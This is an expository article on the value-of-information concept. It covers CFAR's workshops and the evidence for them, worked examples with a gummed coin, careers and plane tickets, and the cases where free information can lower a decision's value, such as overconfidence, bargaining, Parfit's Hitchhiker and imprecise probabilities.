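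In 2013 CFAR acknowledged that nobody had yet tested its material in rigorous long-term studies. It later surveyed people who attended in 2014 and 2015, before the workshop and about a year later. On average, they reported greater well-being in the second survey. But there was no control group, and people often sign up for such a workshop when they are dissatisfied with their lives, so some would have felt better a year later anyway.

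A LessWrong commenter proposed a stronger test in 2013. CFAR would sell discounted places to people who knew they might get either the real course or a set of impressive-sounding platitudes, then compare the two groups after six months or a year. Even this would measure the effect of the whole workshop, including the food, the friendships and about twenty other classes. To learn what VoI contributes, CFAR would have to leave it out for some groups and compare participants' later decisions, for example whether those taught VoI did more research before signing a lease and less before choosing a film.

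Average ratings can also hide rare bad experiences. When CFAR announced in September 2025 that it would run workshops again, Sabien, who had left in 2019, advised against going. He wrote that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first, although he thought at least 95% of participants had been unaffected. CFAR tells people with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably not attend. In the same announcement, it asked readers to suggest what data to collect about the workshops' effects.

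### Workshops in 2025 and 2026

CFAR paused its workshops in 2020 and restarted them in November 2025, and VoI no longer seems to have its own place in them. Sabien describes "Units of Exchange" as a class taught near the start of every workshop, often first. After the November workshop, CFAR listed eleven classic classes and activities it had kept, and "Units of Exchange" wasn't one of them. CFAR doesn't mention the class in its announcement for the workshop of 30 September to 4 October 2026 either, though it names only a few classes there as examples. When CFAR reviewed the concepts it had spread, after about 1,900 people had attended its longer programmes, it highlighted three concepts other than VoI.

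The most detailed evidence is CFAR's *Sample Schedule*, which covers four days of classes and has no session on VoI. Instructors may still bring it up in other classes or in conversation. The closest activity is an evening when participants "design and execute cheap experiments" to find out what happens if they sing in public or ask a stranger for something. These resemble the small trials of 2012, but the schedule includes no estimate of each one's value.

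## Where the simple rule fails, and what its defenders reply

Some complaints about VoI apply only to the short versions, because of what they leave out. Others also apply to the full calculation, because it assumes that a person can list their options and estimate how likely each answer is.

### Options nobody has listed

Muehlhauser had suggested career choice as a classic use of VoI, but Vaniver found it the hardest of his examples to apply VoI to. He could start from a uniform prior for the gummed coin and from the experts' ratings for the Californian sites, but a student choosing a career has no comparable starting point. There are hundreds or thousands of careers, and Vaniver would compare them on stress, income, risk of unemployment, satisfaction and status. Income figures are easy to find, but stress is harder to judge, and unemployment over a whole working life is very hard to predict.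 It also isn't clear how much weight to give each factor.

He suggests narrowing the list of careers first. An aptitude test can use a student's answers about their personality to produce a list of perhaps six to twenty careers. Quickly scoring each one then shows which facts could still change the choice. For example, a student who faints at the sight of blood has no reason to look up surgeons' pay.

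Vaniver concludes that VoI is "best suited to situations where you've done the background research". Before then, a person can't predict what research would find, so its value is hard to estimate. He borrows the term "small world" from Ken Binmore's book *Rational Decisions* for a situation in which a person can list all the options and possible outcomes in advance. Chess is a small world, despite its enormous number of positions, because the rules determine every position that could follow. People who thought the Earth was flat were in a large world, where such a list isn't possible, and would have gained little by assigning a probability to every other shape it might have. Vaniver would have given some probability to "not flat" and waited for evidence before considering specific shapes.

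This is a limit of VoI itself, but Vaniver thinks the concept can still help the student decide when to stop. He recommends keeping an upper and a lower bound for each estimate and watching how far new facts move them. If the last few facts hardly moved the bounds, the next few probably won't either, so the student can stop then instead of waiting until they are tired.

A student can roughly estimate the value of looking into one more career. If careers come up in random order, the twenty-first has a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all twenty before it. If an improvement would be worth $20,000 on average, looking into the twenty-first is worth about $950. But the order may not be random. An aptitude test that covers only common jobs will suggest only common jobs, and a student who looks into twenty of those will learn little about the rest.

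A commenter on Vaniver's post thought people could use VoI earlier than he said they could, because Hubbard's clients get usable numbers from calibrated guesses. But those clients usually arrive with a proposal, such as an advertising campaign, and calibrated guesses can't supply an option that nobody has thought of.

Hearing about a new option may not be enough either. *Finding Useful Things*, a LessWrong post, argues that the best way to judge whether something is useful is often to learn it, and gives the example of getting better at visualizing things. If so, finding out whether such a skill is worthwhile takes almost as much time and effort as learning it. A few trial lessons would take less, but they are a good test only if early progress predicts the eventual benefit.

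### When the first evidence is worth nothing

In his handbook paragraph, Sabien assumes that information has diminishing returns, which is true of his search for plane tickets. If fares are spread evenly between $500 and $1,500, the lowest fare a traveller finds will average $1,000 after checking one ticket, $833 after two, $750 after three and $700 after four, so each extra check saves less than the one before.

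Evidence about a doubtful claim, by contrast, may have to build up before it changes a choice. Suppose Vaniver's friend raises the stake on the gummed coin from $12 to $17. The bet is now good only if *p* is above about 71%, so without more evidence the player should refuse. One gum-down flip raises the average of *p* to 2/3, which is still too low, so a single flip is worth nothing. Two gum-down flips raise it to 3/4, and the bet then has an expected profit of $1. The chance of seeing two is one in three, so a pair of flips is worth 33 cents.

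The figures below follow from Vaniver's uniform prior, but only the first and last at the $12 stake appear in his post.

| What the player sees before deciding | VoI at a $12 stake | VoI at a $17 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flip | $2.00 | $0 |
| 2 flips | $2.00 | $0.33 |
| 3 flips | $2.40 | $0.55 |
| 4 flips | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| *p* exactly | $3.00 | $1.02 |

If the friend charged 10 cents a flip, a player with the $17 stake who considered only the next flip would never buy one. A player who planned two flips ahead would buy one, stop if it landed gum up, and otherwise buy another, which by then would be worth 67 cents. On average, this plan costs 15 cents and gains 33.

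The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the general effect in 1984. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) explains that each option is best over some range of beliefs. If a person's belief is well inside one of these ranges, a small piece of evidence won't move it out of that range, so the evidence has no value.

Whitmeyer replies that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. He measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move a person's beliefs, and lets the person choose the most useful evidence of any given size. Each additional amount is then worth no more than the last, and even a very small amount is worth something, because the person can swap a weak test for a small chance of a strong one. At the $17 stake, a 30% chance of being told whether the bet is good is worth 31 cents, while one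 flip is worth nothing, even though the flip contains slightly more information by the usual measure in information theory. If the person instead gets the least useful evidence of each size, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

People planning their own trials can sometimes make the same swap. Gwern calculated that he needed about 53 pairs of nights to test melatonin properly. Someone with ten doubtful supplements and a hundred free nights would probably do better to test one well than to give each ten nights. The full formula allows for all this if a person compares whole plans, so the fault is in the simple rule.

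### When free information does harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a rational person's choice. The proof rests on the person's freedom to ignore any answer *y*. If *a*₀ is the best action without the evidence, then:

**E<sub>y</sub> [ max<sub>a</sub> E(U(a) | y) ] ≥ E<sub>y</sub> [ E(U(a₀) | y) ] = E(U(a₀))**

The theorem applies when a person has exact probabilities, knows how reliable the evidence is, updates correctly and then takes the action with the highest expected value. It also requires that nobody else reacts to what the person knows, that getting the evidence doesn't change the available actions or their payoffs, and that the chance of each answer doesn't depend on how the person will respond to it.

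Overconfidence is enough to break these conditions. A player at the $17 stake who wrongly believes that the gummed coin always lands the same way would refuse the bet without a flip. After one gum-down flip, they would feel certain of winning and accept, although under the uniform prior the bet loses $1 on average. This happens half the time, so the free flip costs them 50 cents on average. The obvious remedy is calibration practice of the kind Hubbard gives his clients.

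Other people's reactions to what someone knows cause a different problem. A LessWrong commenter objected that someone is better off not hearing a threat, because the person making it then can't expect any concessions. Another replied that it would be better still to hear the threat without the other side knowing. The harm does come from the other side knowing that the threat was heard. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), teaching material from a society for research on imprecise probability, describes a game in which both players would prefer one of them not to learn a free fact, but only if the other player would know that the first had learned it.

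Selling a used car can work the same way (the prices are invented). The seller values her car at $5,000 if it is sound and $1,000 if it is faulty. The buyer values it at $1,000 more in either case, and both think the two cases equally likely. They agree on $3,500, so each expects to gain $500. A mechanic then offers the seller a free inspection, but she has no way to prove the result to the buyer. If the buyer knows about the inspection, he will assume the car is faulty if she is still willing to take $3,500. They can then trade only if the car is faulty, for perhaps $1,500, and each expects to gain $250. If she has the inspection done in secret, she can sell a faulty car for $3,500 and keep a sound one, for an expected gain of $1,250. The inspection is therefore worth −$250 to her if the buyer knows about it and $750, at his expense, if he doesn't.

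Secrecy doesn't help in every case. A 2018 post by Diffractor, which LessWrong files under VoI, discusses situations in which what people see depends on what they would do after seeing it. In one, known as Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver who can reliably predict people's behaviour finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and will take them to town only if they will pay on arrival. Once the traveller can see that they are safely in town, paying would only lose them money. A traveller who always takes the best action given what they see would therefore refuse to pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert. If they had to decide without seeing where they were, they would choose to pay, and be rescued. Acting on what they see is better for the traveller wherever they are, but it makes them less likely to reach town.

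If a traveller can bind themselves to pay before they meet the driver, they avoid the problem, because they have in effect regained the ability to ignore what they see. Few choices about flats or supplements involve such a predictor, although lenders and employers do try to judge how people will behave once they have the money or the job.

Good's theorem also assumes exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, shows that under plausible theories of how people with imprecise beliefs decide, the theorem doesn't extend to these people, who can't narrow a chance to a single number. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and someone is offered a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The bet is worth $2.50 on average. A friend then offers to reveal whether the coin "agrees" with last night's football result, where heads agrees with a home win and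 tails with anything else. The person has no idea how likely a home win was. If the friend reports agreement, the chance of heads becomes equal to the chance of a home win, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A report of disagreement leaves it just as uncertain. A cautious person who judges a bet by the lowest average payoff it could have will refuse after either report, so listening costs them $2.50 on average.

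They could keep the $2.50 by committing beforehand to take the bet whatever the friend reports. Bradley and Steele acknowledge that their analysis depends on how people approach a sequence of decisions, and that this may be controversial. Hubbard avoids the difficulty by using calibration exercises to press clients for exact probabilities, though some clients may not have beliefs that precise.

A spoiled mystery play is easier to deal with. Someone with a ticket might pay a friend not to name the murderer, because knowing would ruin the evening. The information changes the payoff as well as the person's beliefs. Vaniver keeps peace of mind separate from VoI, and a defender can treat the lost enjoyment the same way, as a downside of learning. Sabien defines VoI as how much better one's life will be, without making this separation. People who use that definition should remember that information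 can reduce their pleasure as well as take time and money.

### Learning with no decision in view

Under Vaniver's definition, a fact that could never change a decision has no value. Johannes C. Mayer takes the opposite view in the title of a 2022 LessWrong post, "Gathering Information you won't use directly is often useful". Tomasik (2017), in *Learning "Useless Information" Is Not Useless*, argues that all learning has some value, even if a person forgets it or never directly applies it, partly because learning exercises the mind.

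A defender of VoI can reply that future decisions count too. If an hour's reading about first aid has a 2% chance of someday preventing a $5,000 loss, it is worth $100, even though the reader has no decision to make today. The theory allows VoI to cover several decisions, but introductory accounts usually consider only one because the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable with more, according to a commenter who had tried to build more general models for a dissertation.

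The reply works for decisions that a person can foresee. A comment on johnswentworth's *Lessons on Value of Information From Civ* (2020), a post about the strategy game Civilization, advises against looking for facts that bear directly on one's plans, because people often have to understand how a whole system works before they can tell which parts matter to them. Gwern's Redshift trial, which had an unforeseen effect on his choice of light bulbs, is a small example. Counting future decisions is right in principle, but nobody has a list of them, so the large-world problem returns in practice.

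The benefit of mental exercise falls outside VoI. If a geometry course makes someone better at reasoning, they benefit even if they never use a theorem. They can add this benefit to the VoI when deciding whether to take the course, just as they would add their enjoyment of it.

*Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering* recommends that people who can't say what they will need to know take a brief look at many fields. A first physics course teaches more than an eighth course does, so a person learns most quickly where they know least. This approach is sensible for finding out which questions exist, but less useful for learning a language or a programming tool, where someone who stops after the first lesson may have learned nothing they can use.

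### Excuses for more research, and for less

Calculating VoI takes time, and sometimes the answer isn't worth it. *When To Find More Information*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum, refers readers to its writer's dissertation but tells them to read only six pages. In those pages, the writer explains that doing the basics is a better use of time than quantitative modelling. *What do you need to know to make a decision* reduces the basics to five questions that take about five minutes:

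1. What is the decision?
2. Which important facts are missing?
3. Would knowing more change the decision?
4. Is there a way to find out?
5. Would the answer be worth its cost?

The last question usually has an obvious answer, and the person should try some arithmetic only when it doesn't. Unlike Sotala's six steps, this list covers both the cost of the information and the chance that it would change the decision.

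People can also use VoI to justify research they simply enjoy. *Collecting and hoarding crap, useless information*, a LessWrong post, warns that accumulating useless facts is dangerous because it feels productive. Its writer had happily learned statistics from baseball and read a lot of history, but found study much harder after choosing a subject to work on systematically. Another LessWrong user complained that people on the site usually forget the downsides of gathering information, and asked whether it would be rational to read all of Wikipedia. The person they were criticising agreed that it wouldn't, but defended curiosity as a good rule for most people, because the benefits of information usually outweigh the downsides for them. Neither offered evidence about how often this is true.

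People may also research the wrong questions. *A common failure mode for people who pride themselves in being foxes* argues that foxes, people who like to draw on many sources instead of one big idea, often spend too much time on randomised trials and too little on informal arguments, partly because they want to feel that they have hard facts. It suggests using VoI to correct this, since evidence that moves one belief from 50% to 60% can be worth more than evidence that moves another from 50% to 95%.

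An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose a project gains $1,000 if a claim is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, and a trial will move the probability from 50% to either 95% or 5%. The trial is worth $450. If $10,000 is at stake instead, an argument that moves the probability to either 60% or 40% is worth $1,000. High stakes aren't enough by themselves, because the argument would be worth nothing if the larger project were worth starting only above 70%.

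johnswentworth thinks the commoner mistake is to gather too little. In one version of Civilization, the game hides the order in which players can develop technologies, and players can pay to reveal where a particular technology is. By johnswentworth's estimate, knowing the right branch out of four roughly halves the work of reaching it. He deliberately watched for chances to buy information over several games, and still regularly noticed that he had bought too little. The technologies already on the screen were easy to compare, and he kept choosing among them when he should have been finding out where the important one was.

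He believes the gains are far larger outside the game, where information could reduce costs by a factor of 50 or 500. Those figures are about right if there are 100 or 1,000 equally likely paths, only one leads to the prize, and someone can reveal which. In real projects, people can seldom get such a clear answer, and several paths may be worth taking. A commenter pointed out that the game provides a perfect map of the problem, while in real life people have to draw their own. The player's account is good evidence that he overlooked valuable information despite being attentive, but it is weak evidence of how much other people miss.

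Psychologists have proposed that people have an intrinsic motivation to seek information, which might lead them to gather too much. Lidayan and Acerbi, in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, point out that most information available in realistic settings has no use, so people need some way to estimate its value. In their model, the value of information is the resulting increase in expected rewards, and people follow this measure imperfectly. Researchers can judge people's searches against the measure, but it doesn't show by itself whether most people search too much or too little.

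None of these critics discusses CFAR's version of VoI, although some of their complaints apply to it. CFAR's checklist includes Yudkowsky's $20 exercise ball as an example. johnswentworth uses a similar purchase, a standing desk, to illustrate the opposite mistake of trying the first improvement that comes to mind instead of looking for a better one. Either buyer could call the purchase "high VoI". To justify the ball, Yudkowsky would have to say what result would make him keep using it, and why spending $20 and a few weeks on it was better than finding out what else might help his back.
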